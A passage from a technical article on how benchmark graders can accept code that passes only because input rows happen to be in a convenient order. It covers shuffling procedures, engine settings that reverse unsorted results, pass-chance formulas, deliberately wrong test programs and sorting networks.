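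Using a larger set doesn't necessarily expose the accidental order either, because the hash table grows with the set. One person in the thread drew a thousand numbers between 1 and 1,000 and saw them come out sorted, because the number of slots in the table exceeded the largest value. A test needs values well above the number of slots, or negative ones. A reply on Python's bug tracker uses the set {-5, -1, 13, 17}, which printed as 17, -5, 13, -1.

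With strings, the same fault would probably have shown up sooner. D'Aprano (2016), in *How well do you know Python?*, notes that recent versions of Python randomise hashes, so a set of strings can come out in a different order each time the same code runs. Integer hashes stay the same between runs, so numeric tests are more prone to lucky passes. A grader that fixes the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED` to make its runs repeatable also fixes one accidental order for strings, so it should run each program under several seeds. Since version 3.7, Python dictionaries have kept insertion order, so they preserve whatever order the input had.

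The designers of the programming language Go randomised the order in which a program goes through a map, Go's equivalent of a dictionary, to remind programmers that the order isn't guaranteed. A Go program that relies on a particular order is likely to fail during testing, whereas the Python function above failed only on an unusual input.

### Order that a later step depends on

The fault is easy to overlook when the program does sort, or when its output looks unrelated to the order of the input. The three programs below are all wrong, but they pass when the fixture is in a convenient order.

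The first program sorts only by score, although tied players should be in alphabetical order. Dara's score is 77 again, the same as Chen's. Python's sort is stable, so the two stay in their original order.

| Order of the input | Output of the sort by score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ana 91, Ben 84, Chen 77, Dara 77, Eli 52 | Ana, Ben, Chen, Dara, Eli | pass |
| Dara 77, Ana 91, Eli 52, Chen 77, Ben 84 | Ana, Ben, Dara, Chen, Eli | fail |

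Only the relative order of Chen and Dara matters here, so a shuffle that leaves Chen ahead of Dara won't reveal the fault, even if it moves everything else.

The second program should report each player's latest score. It fills a dictionary row by row, so each row overwrites any earlier row for the same player. The function `drop_duplicates` with `keep="last"` in pandas, a Python library for tables, has the same weakness because it keeps the last row in the table, which may not be the one with the latest date.

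| Order of Ana's rows | Score the program keeps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: 88, then 9 March: 91 | 91 | pass |
| 9 March: 91, then 1 March: 88 | 88 | fail |

The third program computes a running total and the change from the previous day, but never sorts by date. Suppose a player won 10, 15 and 5 points on three days. The columns marked "unsorted" show what the program computes if the rows arrive in the order 3 March, 1 March, 2 March.

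| Date | Points | Running total | Running total, unsorted | Change | Change, unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 10 | 10 | 15 | none | +5 |
| 2 March | 15 | 25 | 30 | +5 | +5 |
| 3 March | 5 | 30 | 5 | −10 | none |

Sorting the finished table by date doesn't fix it, because the wrong numbers are already attached to the dates. A test that checks only the overall total will still pass, since the points add up to 30 in any order.

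The last two faults change the values in the output as well as their order, so even an order-blind comparator such as BIRD's will reject them on unsorted data but accept them by luck on sorted data. An auditor of a benchmark that uses set comparison should look for these steps as well as for questions with a LIMIT.

### Settings that reverse or shuffle unsorted results

Several engines can disturb the physical order on request, without any change to the fixture:

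| Setting | Effect on a SELECT without ORDER BY | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite: `reverse_unordered_selects` | reverses the result | query plans that are hard to reverse |
| ClickHouse: `inject_random_order_for_select_without_order_by` | shuffles the result | subqueries, `INSERT ... SELECT` |
| PostgreSQL with pg_disorder: `reverse` mode | reverses the result | a longer list, given below |
| PostgreSQL with pg_disorder: `shuffle` mode | shuffles the result from a seed | the same list |

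SQLite's setting is the oldest of the three in the documents. drh (2009) first described it in the manual without mentioning exceptions. The current manual describes a reversal only for "many" queries and recommends running an application several times with the setting on and off. With the setting on, the unsorted players query would return Eli, Dara, Chen, Ben, Ana on the original fixture and fail.

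ClickHouse, an analytical database, has a setting that adds a random shuffle to the outermost query only. If that query is a UNION, ClickHouse shuffles each part separately, so the setting alone does not mix rows from different parts. The manual describes the setting as useful only for testing and development.

PostgreSQL has no such built-in switch, which Champier regretted in 2019, but PGXN's *pg_disorder* describes a small extension that now supplies one. Its `reverse` mode needs no configuration and produces the same test failures every time as long as the query plan stays the same. The page recommends `reverse` for routine test runs and `shuffle`, with several seeds, for a broader search.

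Reversal can miss a test that relies on insertion order, because the extension reverses whatever order the plan delivers, and that need not be insertion order. The page gives the example of a table whose ids run from 1 to 10 and an index that holds them in descending order. PostgreSQL reads the index, so the plan delivers 10 down to 1. The extension reverses this to 1 up to 10, which is the order the test expects, so the test passes. With the setting off, the same plan would return 10 down to 1 and the test would fail. Requiring a pass both with and without reversal therefore catches such a test, unless PostgreSQL changes the plan between the two runs.

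In `shuffle` mode, the order depends on the seed, the plan and the exact text of the query. Running the same query twice in one session gives the same order, so an auditor has to vary the seed to see more orders. If the seed is 0, the extension picks a random one and writes it to the server's log so that someone can replay a failure.

Because the permutation depends on the query's text, two models might submit the same unsorted query with different spacing, receive different permutations under the same seed, and get different verdicts. This is especially likely on a top-one question, where a single lucky row is enough to pass. Running each query with several seeds reduces the effect. Shuffling the stored data once and giving every model the same copy avoids it when all the queries use the same plan.

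The list of exceptions matters more for text-to-SQL than for ordinary application tests. pg_disorder leaves these queries alone:

- queries with GROUP BY, aggregates such as counts and sums, or DISTINCT
- UNION, INTERSECT and EXCEPT
- window functions, and therefore most running totals written in SQL
- recursive queries, and queries that lock the rows they read
- queries inside functions, procedures and triggers
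- `INSERT ... SELECT`

Many benchmark questions ask for a ranking of groups, such as countries by number of players. The reference query needs a GROUP BY, and a model that omits the sort will usually still write the GROUP BY, so pg_disorder leaves its result unchanged. A clean run with the extension therefore doesn't show whether the model's queries for these questions sort their results.

None of the three settings disturbs a query that has an ORDER BY but lacks the required second key. They act only when the ORDER BY is missing, so a query that sorts by score alone and happens to put tied players in the right order will still pass. However, pg_disorder does disturb the query with a sorted subquery and no outer sort. That query may have returned the right order on every ordinary run, so the grader's makers have to decide whether it should fail.

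Loading a fixture while pg_disorder is active can change the order of its rows. `CREATE TABLE AS SELECT` stores the rows in the disturbed order, but `INSERT ... SELECT` keeps the order of the source. RubyDoc.info documents a tool for the web framework Ruby on Rails that goes further than pg_disorder in one respect, because it adds an ordering to database queries during tests, including subqueries.

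These settings find faults that years of testing missed. In August 2026, Yaroslav K reported in *Tests rely on unspecified row order of SELECT without ORDER BY* that about 70 tests of the Python web framework Django checked for a specific order although their queries had no ORDER BY. Yaroslav K found these tests, which passed "by coincidence rather than by contract", by running Django's tests under pg_disorder. The fix added a sort where the order mattered and used a comparison that ignores order where it didn't. The fault was in the tests' expected output, and the code under test may have been fine.

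### Order assumptions in tests that language models write

Language models make the same mistake when they write tests. For *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Mistral Large, two models from 2024, to extend the existing test files of the database engines SAP HANA, MySQL, DuckDB and SQLite. They ran the tests 30 times on unchanged code and called a test flaky if it passed in some runs and failed in others.

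They found 115 flaky tests and inspected them by hand. In 72 (63%), the cause was reliance on an order that nothing guarantees. In one example, GPT-4o wrote a test that combined two rows with the form of UNION that removes duplicates. This form need not preserve row order, but the test required the rows to come back in the order they were written.

Flaky tests were rare. The two models produced 89 for DuckDB, compared with roughly 158,000 tests that passed. The researchers count a test once for every database configuration it runs on, so a single faulty test can appear several times. But they found no flaky tests among the 236,185 existing tests for DuckDB.

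All 72 order-related cases were DuckDB tests. A test with a forgotten ORDER BY can be flaky only if the order changes between runs, and SQLite normally repeats the same order, so such a test would pass all 30 times. The absence of SQLite cases therefore doesn't mean that the models wrote better tests for SQLite, and we can't tell from the study how many of the roughly 179,000 passing SQLite tests depend on an accidental order. Rerunning them with `reverse_unordered_selects` switched on would give a first estimate.

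The models also copied faults from the tests they were shown. Berndt and colleagues modified existing tests by adding a check that failed at random half the time, and the models copied this check into two thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL. The researchers didn't try this with a missing ORDER BY, but the models would probably copy that too, since it looks like a more natural mistake.

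If a model-written grader includes a test that expects an accidental order, repeated runs can reveal the problem on DuckDB, because the test will sometimes reject a correct program. On SQLite, the test will give the same result every time, so repeated runs will make it look reliable.

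## Shuffling the input

Shuffling the data works for database tables, Python lists, CSV files and spreadsheets, while an engine setting can change the row order only in the result of a database query. The auditor puts the same rows in a new order, runs the solution again and compares its output with the reference answer. In the players example, this meant moving Dara's row to the front by hand. An audit of hundreds of tasks needs a procedure, because a random order can make a bad test by leaving the winner in the first row, changing the correct answer or happening to match the target order.

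### The procedure

1. Check that the task allows a shuffle. A question about "the first row", for example, does not.
2. Move whole rows. A script that shuffles the name column and the score column separately may give Ana's 91 to Dara, which creates new data with a different correct answer.
3. Draw the new order from a random generator with a recorded seed. Save the shuffled data too, since another version of the same library may turn the seed into a different order.
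4. Compare the new order with the target order, and draw again if it is unsuitable.
5. Run the reference solution on the shuffled data and compare its answer with the old one.
6. Run the solution under test, without letting the model rewrite it.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with other seeds.

Step 5 also tests the reference. If its answer changes, there may be a tie, the question may depend on row order, or the reference may be missing a sort and have been right by luck. The change is correct only if the task asks for something that depends on row order, such as tied players in order of arrival, and then the grader should use the new answer. Decimal totals can also change slightly because computers round after each addition. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. A comparator that checks every digit could reject a correct total after a shuffle.

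Each task needs its own seed, because a generator restarted from the same seed applies the same permutation to every list of the same length. Suppose forty tasks each have three rows, already in the target order, and every submitted solution lacks its sort. With one shared seed, there is a one in six chance that all forty solutions pass; otherwise, none do. Building the seed from the task's name and the shuffle number avoids this.

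Steps 3 and 4 take a few lines of Python:

```python
import random

def shuffle_rows(rows, key, seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    while True:
        new = rng.sample(rows, len(rows))
        keys = [key(row) for row in new]
        if keys != sorted(keys) and keys != sorted(keys, reverse=True):
            return new
```

For the players task, `key` returns the negative score, so ascending keys put the highest score first. The function compares keys instead of rows, so it also rejects an order that differs from the target only in how tied players are arranged. It never finishes if there are only two rows or if all rows tie. With two rows, the grader should run both orders.

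In a database, the shuffle must change the order in which the engine returns the rows. An SQLite table with fixed integer ids undoes the shuffle, so the auditor should apply the check to the output of the unsorted query, not to the file.

### The chance that a shuffle restores the target order

If $n$ rows all have different sort keys, they can stand in $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ orders. A fair shuffle makes every order equally likely, and only one of them is the target, so

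$$P(\text{target}) = \frac{1}{n!}.$$

For the five players, the chance is 1/120.

Ties raise it. Suppose that the rows form groups of $m_1, m_2, \dots$ tied rows and that the comparator accepts any order within a group, as *ABISS* does with its blocks. The first group can then stand in $m_1!$ orders, the second in $m_2!$, and so on, and every combination is acceptable:

$$P(\text{target}) = \frac{m_1!\, m_2! \cdots}{n!}.$$

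If Chen and Dara tie, the chance is $2!/5! = 1/60$.

For an ordered top $k$ without ties, only the first $k$ positions matter. The other $n-k$ rows can follow in any of $(n-k)!$ orders, which gives

$$P(\text{top } k) = \frac{(n-k)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)}.$$

For the question "who is first?", $k$ is 1 and the chance is $1/n$. If the grader compares sets, as BIRD's does, the top $k$ rows can also be in any order, and the chance rises to $k!(n-k)!/n!$.

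The formula is different when the second sort key is missing. The sort by score has already put everyone but the tied players in the right place, so the chance of a correct result is $1/(m_1!\, m_2! \cdots)$, where $m_1, m_2, \ldots$ are the sizes of the tied groups, however long the list is.

Here are the chances for the players table:

| Task and fault | One random shuffle | Three independent shuffles |
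|---|---|---|
| Full list, no sort | 1/120 | 1/1,728,000 |
| Full list with one tied pair in either order, no sort | 1/60 | 1/216,000 |
| Top three in order, no sort | 1/60 | 1/216,000 |
| Top three compared as a set, no sort | 1/10 | 1/1,000 |
| Top scorer, no sort | 1/5 | 1/125 |
| One tied pair in alphabetical order, sort by score only | 1/2 | 1/8 |

Three shuffles are enough to bring the chance of a lucky pass below 1% for the top scorer, but the missing second key needs seven. For the tied pair, it is quicker to make sure that at least one shuffle puts Dara ahead of Chen.

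In these formulas, $n$ is the number of rows the missing sort should have ordered, which can be much smaller than the table's total. If the task is to select three players from a table of ten thousand and rank them, shuffling the whole table puts those three in the target order one time in six.

Lucky passes on small inputs like this add up over a benchmark. If a model omits the sort in all forty of a benchmark's three-row ranking tasks, one naive shuffle per task, not checked against the target order, leaves $40 \times 1/6 \approx 6.7$ lucky passes on average. Requiring each solution to pass two independent naive shuffles lowers the average to $40 \times 1/36 \approx 1.1$, but the chance of at least one lucky pass is still about two in three. A model that omits the sort in only four of the tasks would average a tenth as many lucky passes.

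### Unsuitable permutations

Checking that the shuffled order differs from the target ensures that a do-nothing solution always fails when the output is a full list. Many scripts check only that the rows have moved, which doesn't rule out a shuffle that produces the target. For example, if the fixture holds 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and the task is to sort it, a do-nothing solution fails. Shuffling the fixture into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 moves every item but also sorts the list, so the same solution passes.

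Requiring the shuffle to move every item makes it more likely to produce the target order, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, by accident. Of the 120 orders of these five items, 44 leave none in its original place, and the target is one of them. The chance of producing it therefore rises from 1/120 to 1/44.

If the fixture starts in the target order and has no ties, any movement breaks that order, so the movement check is enough for a full list. With ties, the check can pass on a list that is still in order. For example, if six players have scores of 91, 91, 84, 84, 77 and 77, swapping the two players in each tied pair moves all six rows but leaves the list sorted from highest to lowest.

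The most detailed published rules for shuffling rows are of this kind. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, alter spreadsheets and CSV files to see whether language models still analyse them correctly. For a row shuffle, they require:

- at least five data rows
- a new position for at least 80% of the rows
- a fixed random seed
- exactly the same multiset of rows before and after, including each value's type and formatting

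The last rule catches a common accident, in which software rewrites a spreadsheet and turns the text "1" into the number 1. The movement rule is less effective at catching order-dependent code, because it doesn't depend on the target. With five rows, 89 of the 120 orders satisfy it. If Ana starts on top, she stays there in 9 of those 89, so code that returns the first row as the top scorer passes about one time in ten. With a fully random shuffle, the code would pass one time in five.

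A task that asks for the top scorer therefore needs a separate check that the best row does not come first in the input. The best row should not come last either, because reversing the input would put it first.

A grader that uses only reversed input can still pass a program that doesn't sort. Reversing the fixture needs no random numbers and always breaks a strict order, so the do-nothing solution fails on the reversed players table. But `return players[::-1]`, a Python line that returns its input backwards, passes without sorting anything. Running the original and the reversed fixture catches both programs, but a program that compares the first and last scores and flips the list when needed would still pass.

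Reversal also leaves some things in place. The middle player of an odd-numbered list stays in the middle, so code that is meant to find the median score but doesn't sort the list still returns Chen. Neighbouring rows also stay next to each other. For the player who won 10, 15 and 5 points on 1, 2 and 3 March, the largest change between consecutive days, in either direction, is 10. Code that doesn't sort the days also returns 10 if they arrive in reverse, but it wrongly returns 5 if they arrive as 3 March, 1 March, 2 March.

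If the correct ranking of three rows is A, B, C, rejecting that order and its reverse leaves four possible input orders. If the question is only who comes first, A should be neither first nor last in the input, which leaves only B, A, C and C, A, B.

Recording how far a shuffled input is from the target order also helps. One measure is the smallest number of swaps, each exchanging any two items, that would sort it. Of the 120 orders of five players, 10 need only one swap, and these are weak tests. For example, if only Dara and Eli change places, a top-three query without a sort still passes. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) reports models' accuracy at sorting four or five numbers separately for each minimum number of swaps. On lists of four, the paper's own training method was perfect at every level, but a comparison method got worse as the number of swaps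 rose, a difference that an average over easy orders would have hidden.

The checks above cover the do-nothing solution and plain reversal. An auditor can go further and choose inputs by the wrong programs they expose.

### When shuffling is invalid

A shuffle is fair only if a correct solution stays correct afterwards. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for this in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*. The question must not refer to row positions, and values that carry meaning, such as dates and ranks, must stay attached to their rows.

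Some questions break the first condition by asking about the first row, the last row or the row above. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched three table benchmarks for such questions, using words such as "first", "last" and "top", and then had people check the candidates. They removed 3.0% of the questions from WTQ (a benchmark based on Wikipedia tables), 0.6% from a second benchmark and none from the third. The human check matters because the same words also occur in questions that are well suited to shuffling. For example, the answer to "Who is the top scorer?" depends on the scores, and the answer to "Who joined first?" depends on the joining dates if the table has them.

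In some inputs, such as a log without timestamps, the row order may be the only record of the sequence. Shuffling the rows destroys that record, so no program could recover an answer that depends on it. Adding a column with the original row numbers would preserve the sequence, but the task would then have to mention that column.

Shuffling the rows of a spreadsheet can break its formulas. In a running balance, for example, each cell may add that day's payment to the cell above, and if the rows move, these formulas can refer to the wrong payments. Shi and colleagues reject files with such formulas if they can't handle the formulas safely. They also reject files that have merged data cells or depend on row numbers. When they shuffle a file, they leave headers, titles, footnotes and separate blocks of totals in place.

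The task may also specify that the input list is sorted. A function that uses binary search without sorting first is then correct. Binary search finds a value by checking the middle of a sorted list and discarding the half that can't contain it, so shuffling the list would make the function fail. The test author can vary the test with other sorted lists instead. If the fixture is sorted but the task doesn't specify this, the function passes only by luck.

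### Random lists and partial credit

A benchmark that generates its inputs can put them in random order from the start instead of shuffling a fixture later. In *SortBench*, Herbold (2025) asked seven models, all now old, to sort lists of numbers or strings without running code. The list lengths double from 2 to 256 items, and there are ten lists of each length for each of 18 kinds of task, or 1,440 lists in all. Twelve kinds test sorting on random lists. Three use lists that are already sorted, to check separately whether a model can repeat a list without changing it, and three use lists that contain every item twice.

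A long list generated at random is very unlikely to be sorted already, but a two-item list is sorted half the time. With plain random draws, about 60 of the 120 two-item lists in the twelve main tasks would need no sorting, as would about 5 of the 120 four-item lists. This has almost no effect on the scores because Herbold weights each list by its length, so the two-item lists count for only 0.4% of a task's score.

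Partial credit is a bigger problem. Herbold scores the order of an output by the share of all pairs that are out of order, $UP$, and the share of neighbouring pairs that are out of order, $UN$. A second score falls if the model drops or adds items. For an output that parses as a list, the total is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(1 - \frac{UP + UN}{2}\right) + \text{faithfulness}\right].$$

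A model that repeats a random list unchanged has on average half of its pairs out of order in both counts, so it scores 0.5 for order. It scores 1 for faithfulness because it changes no items, and its total is about 0.75. Two of the seven models scored lower than that on the basic tasks, Llama 3.1 with 0.727 and DeepSeek-R1 with 0.562.

These two models did sort, with order scores of 0.989 and 0.823. They lost points for dropped items and for output in the wrong format. But an auditor who saw only the totals couldn't tell a model that sorts and loses items from one that does nothing. A test with partial credit should therefore report the do-nothing solution's score.

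SortBench's overall average also includes already-sorted lists. Herbold reports them in a separate group, but the overall figures match a plain average over all 18 kinds of task, so these lists make up a sixth of the result.

### Running stored code on reordered records

Shuffling one file is enough to test a query that runs once, but a data pipeline runs repeatedly as new records come in, and each run updates the same tables. *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) tested whether pipelines written by language models depend on how the records arrive.

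Each of the 40 tasks asks for a script in DuckDB's SQL dialect. The model could try its script on one fixed snapshot of records and had up to three turns to repair it. Kothari then stored the script and ran it again on the same records under different delivery schedules. Some schedules delivered records late, out of order, or twice. Others stopped halfway and restarted, or sent old records again. Kothari computed the reference answer from the complete set of records, so it was the same for every schedule. A fixed seed made each schedule repeatable.

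Suppose a pipeline is meant to keep each player's latest score, and Ana scored 88 on 1 March and 91 on 9 March. If the pipeline keeps whichever record arrived last, it correctly returns 91 when the records arrive in date order, but it returns 88 if the 1 March record is delayed and arrives second. Its pass on the snapshot was lucky because those records happened to be in date order.

Eleven models wrote five scripts for each task. Here are six of them:

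| Model | Pass on the snapshot | Silent failures among those passes | Pass on the harder order test | Pass on the hardest repetition test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 7.0% | 100.0% | 93.0% |
| Opus 5 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 48.2% | 98.9% | 51.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 52.2% | 78.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 99.2% | 73.7% | 48.0% | 37.0% |
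| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% | 34.3% | 33.4% |

Across the eleven models, between 86% and 100% of the scripts passed on the snapshot, so the snapshot test hardly distinguished the models. Between 7.0% and 79.2% of the passing scripts then failed silently under at least one schedule, meaning they produced a wrong result without an error message.

Most of these failures, however, are not lucky passes. The strong models nearly always handled late and out-of-order records, and failed mainly on records that arrived twice. Quoting the 79.2% as a rate of order-dependent code therefore overstates the problem, especially for current models. The two weakest models in the table also had serious problems with order.

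The order tests also split the records into batches, which can itself cause a script to fail. Kothari included a control that splits the records but keeps them in order. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed it every time, but Codestral passed only 60.8% of the time and Qwen3-Coder-Next 68.2%, so some of their scripts failed because of the batches. When Kothari counted only scripts that passed this control, Qwen3-Coder-Next's rate of silent failure fell by 16.1 points. A grader that changes anything besides the order, such as the file format or the number of files, needs a control that makes the same change but keeps the order.

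Kothari fails a pipeline that discards very late records, although the documentation of Spark, a widely used data-processing system, describes this behaviour. The strict rule is defensible because no task sets a limit on lateness, but a benchmark with such a limit would accept some of these scripts.

Four professional data engineers wrote pipelines for five of the tasks. Their scripts passed each of the two order tests in 3 of 7 cases, and the test with duplicate records in 6 of 9. These samples are too small to compare the engineers with the models, but they suggest that the order tests are not easy.

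Two practical points also apply to ordinary shuffling. First, crashes need to be counted separately from wrong answers. When Kothari added a warning to the prompt that data might arrive late or twice, Sonnet 5's silent failures fell from 48.2% to 10.5%, but its crashes rose from 9.0% to 37.0%. A grader that recorded both as "failed" would have shown only a small improvement. Second, there is little reason to stop at one shuffle, because repeated runs take little computing time and need no further calls to the model. One processor core graded 1,575 runs in 230 seconds.

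### Models that read the table themselves

Running stored code on shuffled data changes only the data. If the model instead sees the shuffled table and answers again, it may also interpret the table differently. A model may do worse on some row orders even when the question does not depend on order, so a lower pass rate when the model answers again does not necessarily mean that the earlier passes were lucky.

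TrustDABench has this ambiguity. Shi and colleagues gave eight models the altered files and let them write new code. They counted how often a model failed on an altered file after answering correctly on the original. Averaged over twelve kinds of change, this failure rate ranged from 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 37.0% for the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Row shuffling, with 102 cases, was one of the least harmful changes. The most harmful was adding rows that were clearly marked as not being real observations.

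The rate counts only changes from right to wrong, so ordinary variation between two attempts also raises it. The small effect of row shuffling is also weak evidence about how common lucky passes are, because Shi and colleagues did not pick tasks whose rows were already in the target order. On most other tasks, a missing sort would not make the result wrong before or after the shuffle.

Dong and colleagues found larger effects when models read the table as text and answered without code. After removing the order-dependent questions, they shuffled rows and columns at random and had another model rate the answers from 0 to 1. These are the average ratings on WTQ:

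| Model | Original table | Rows and columns shuffled | Only rows reversed | Only columns reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

None of these questions depends on the row order, so lucky passes can't explain the drops. Column order seems to matter more than row order, so an auditor who shuffles only rows should expect a smaller effect than the one in the second column. Both models are small and old.

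In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models the same questions in 35 layouts. They found that changes to a table's structure, including shuffling its rows, had no consistent average effect. Individual answers still varied a great deal. Even for the steadiest model, the gap between its best and worst layout averaged 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stable average can therefore hide many questions that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and an auditor who looks only at the changes from right to wrong will mistake some of this variation for lucky passes.

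A full shuffle also doesn't show which feature of an order causes a model's errors. The benchmark *FREB-TQA* (2024) addresses this by moving the row that contains the answer to the top, middle or bottom third of the table. Zhang and colleagues asked three models to find every faulty row that mattered to a question, such as a row with missing values. They moved these rows from the front of the table to the back without changing the table's contents. The share of tables in which a model found them all rose from 61.1% to 72.8% for Qwen Plus and from 43.9% to 60.6% for GPT-5 Mini. The increases were smaller but still present when the models could inspect the table with Python, so access to code doesn't fully remove the effect of row order if the model also reads the table in its prompt.

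The cleanest way to separate luck from reading trouble is to keep the model's code and shuffle only the data under it. If the same program passes on the original order and fails on a valid shuffle, the program depends on the order. This doesn't work when the model answers directly and leaves no code. The auditor then needs two comparisons:

- Ask the same question again with the original table. This shows how often the answer changes without any shuffle.
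- Shuffle the tables of questions for which order can't matter, such as totals. This shows how much the model's reading suffers.

Suppose shuffling the input lowers accuracy by 20 points on ranking questions whose rows were in the target order, and by 8 points on questions about totals. If both kinds of question are about equally hard to read, luck could account for about 12 of the 20 points. The difference gives an estimate of how many passes were lucky across the benchmark, but it can't identify which passes they were.

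## Checking the grader with programs known to be wrong

An auditor can find many of the tests that allow lucky passes before any model takes them, by submitting programs known to be wrong and checking whether the grader rejects them. If a program that leaves the input in its original order passes a test, a model's solution that omits the sorting step will pass too.

On the players task, the reference query without its ORDER BY passes on the original fixture, so that test can't detect a missing sort.

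A wrong program can pass for three reasons: the comparator ignores order, the rows are already in the target order, or the engine returns them sorted anyway, for instance from an index. To check the comparator by itself, the auditor can give it the reference output in reverse (Eli, Dara, Chen, Ben, Ana) without running a query. If the comparator accepts this list, it needs replacing; otherwise, the cause is in the data or the engine.

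Some reference queries sort in more than one place, or only inside a subquery or window function. The auditor should remove one ORDER BY at a time, wherever it appears, and leave any LIMIT in place.

The wrong programs should go through the real grader, because someone who only inspects the fixture can miss an order that the grader creates. For example, a Python grader might run the reference solution first, and the reference might sort the list in place with `x.sort()`. If the grader then passes the same list to the model's function, the function receives sorted input even if the list in the file was shuffled. Running `return x` through the grader reveals the problem, because it passes when it should fail. Giving each program its own copy of the list fixes this.

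A wrong program has to fail at least one of a task's tests, but it doesn't have to fail all of them. An already sorted list is a reasonable edge case for a sorting function, as long as it isn't the only test.

### Five wrong sorters

Other wrong programs expose weaknesses that the do-nothing solution can't. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers in ascending order. Here is what five wrong sorters return for three inputs:

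| Program | [1, 2, 3] | [3, 2, 1] | [10, 2, 9] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sorter | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 9, 10 |
| Returns the input | 1, 2, 3 (pass) | 3, 2, 1 (fail) | 10, 2, 9 (fail) |
| Reverses the input | 3, 2, 1 (fail) | 1, 2, 3 (pass) | 9, 2, 10 (fail) |
| Sorts as text | 1, 2, 3 (pass) | 1, 2, 3 (pass) | 10, 2, 9 (fail) |
| Sorts descending | 3, 2, 1 (fail) | 3, 2, 1 (fail) | 10, 9, 2 (fail) |
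| `list(set(x))` | 1, 2, 3 (pass) | 1, 2, 3 (pass) | 9, 10, 2 (fail) |
| Wrong sorters exposed | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The first two inputs together expose only three of the five wrong programs. Sorting as text fails only when the numbers differ in length, as when "10" is placed before "2". `list(set(x))` returns small numbers in order because of how CPython stores them, so the input needs a number above 7 to expose the error here.

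The list [10, 2, 9] catches all five, but it isn't a complete test. A sorter that goes through the list once from left to right, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, turns 10, 2, 9 into 2, 10, 9 and then into 2, 9, 10, which is correct. On [3, 2, 1] it returns 2, 1, 3 and fails. Another wrong sorter, `sorted(set(x))`, passes on all three inputs because none of them contains a number twice.

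The list [9, 10, 2, 2] exposes all seven wrong sorters. A few lines of Python repeat the check whenever someone changes the inputs or thinks of another mistake:

```python
wrong = {
    "returns the input": lambda x: x,
    "reverses the input": lambda x: x[::-1],
    "sorts as text": lambda x: sorted(x, key=str),
    "sorts descending": lambda x: sorted(x, reverse=True),
    "list(set(x))": lambda x: list(set(x)),
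    "sorted(set(x))": lambda x: sorted(set(x)),
}
for name, program in wrong.items():
    if all(program(list(x)) == sorted(x) for x in inputs):
        print("not caught:", name)
```

No finite set of test inputs can catch every wrong program, because a program could fail only on inputs the set leaves out, such as lists of 19 items. For a restricted kind of sorter, though, mathematicians know exactly which inputs a complete test needs.

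### Sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons between positions in a list. Each comparison swaps the two values if the larger one comes first. The sorter that goes through the list once is a network of this kind, although it doesn't always sort. On three items, it compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3.

If a network sorts every list of $n$ 0s and 1s, it sorts every list of $n$ items. This result, the zero-one principle, reduces the number of inputs to test from $n!$ to $2^n$. Of these $2^n$ lists, $n+1$ are already sorted (for three items, 000, 001, 011 and 111). A comparison changes nothing when its two values are in order, so every network passes on the sorted lists, even the do-nothing solution, which has no comparisons. Testing on them therefore gives no information about a network.

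That leaves the unsorted lists:

$$2^n - n - 1.$$

A test set for sorting networks must include every unsorted list of 0s and 1s. Bundala, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks*, credit this observation to Chung and Ravikumar (1990), in *Bounds on the size of test sets for sorting and related networks*. Parberry explains in *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification* that for each of these lists, there is a network that sorts all the others but not that one, so a test that left the list out would accept a faulty network.

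With three items, two comparisons are enough to build each of these networks:

| Positions compared | 010 | 100 | 101 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 | 010 (fail) | 001 | 011 | 011 |
| 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 | 001 | 010 (fail) | 011 | 011 |
| 1 and 3, then 2 and 3 | 001 | 001 | 101 (fail) | 011 |
| 1 and 2, then 2 and 3 | 001 | 001 | 011 | 101 (fail) |

Each network fails on a different input, so a complete test needs all four inputs.

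The test set grows quickly, from 26 lists for five items to 1,013 for ten and 1,048,555 for twenty. Parberry proves that deciding whether a network sorts is co-NP-complete, even for fairly shallow networks, so probably no fast method works for all of them.

The theorem doesn't carry over to ordinary programs, which can do things that a network can't. A program that reverses its input fails on [1, 2, 3], so a sorted input exposes that mistake. And a program that sorts numbers as text passes on every list of 0s and 1s. But a sorted input can't expose a missing sort in either setting, and a missing sort causes most lucky passes.

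*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for benchmark makers with a more general form of this rule, that the inputs must affect the output. Its example is the function relu, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns 0 passes.

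### Neighbour queries and distilled test suites

For SQL, the input is a whole database, and nobody can list all the databases worth trying. Zhong and colleagues instead generate databases at random and keep the ones that expose wrong queries. They call the wrong queries neighbours of the reference, and each is a mutant with one change. The procedure for one reference query is as follows:

1. Make the neighbours. Change one number, string, comparison operator or column name, or drop one part of the query. Discard any neighbour that doesn't run.
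2. Start with an empty test suite.
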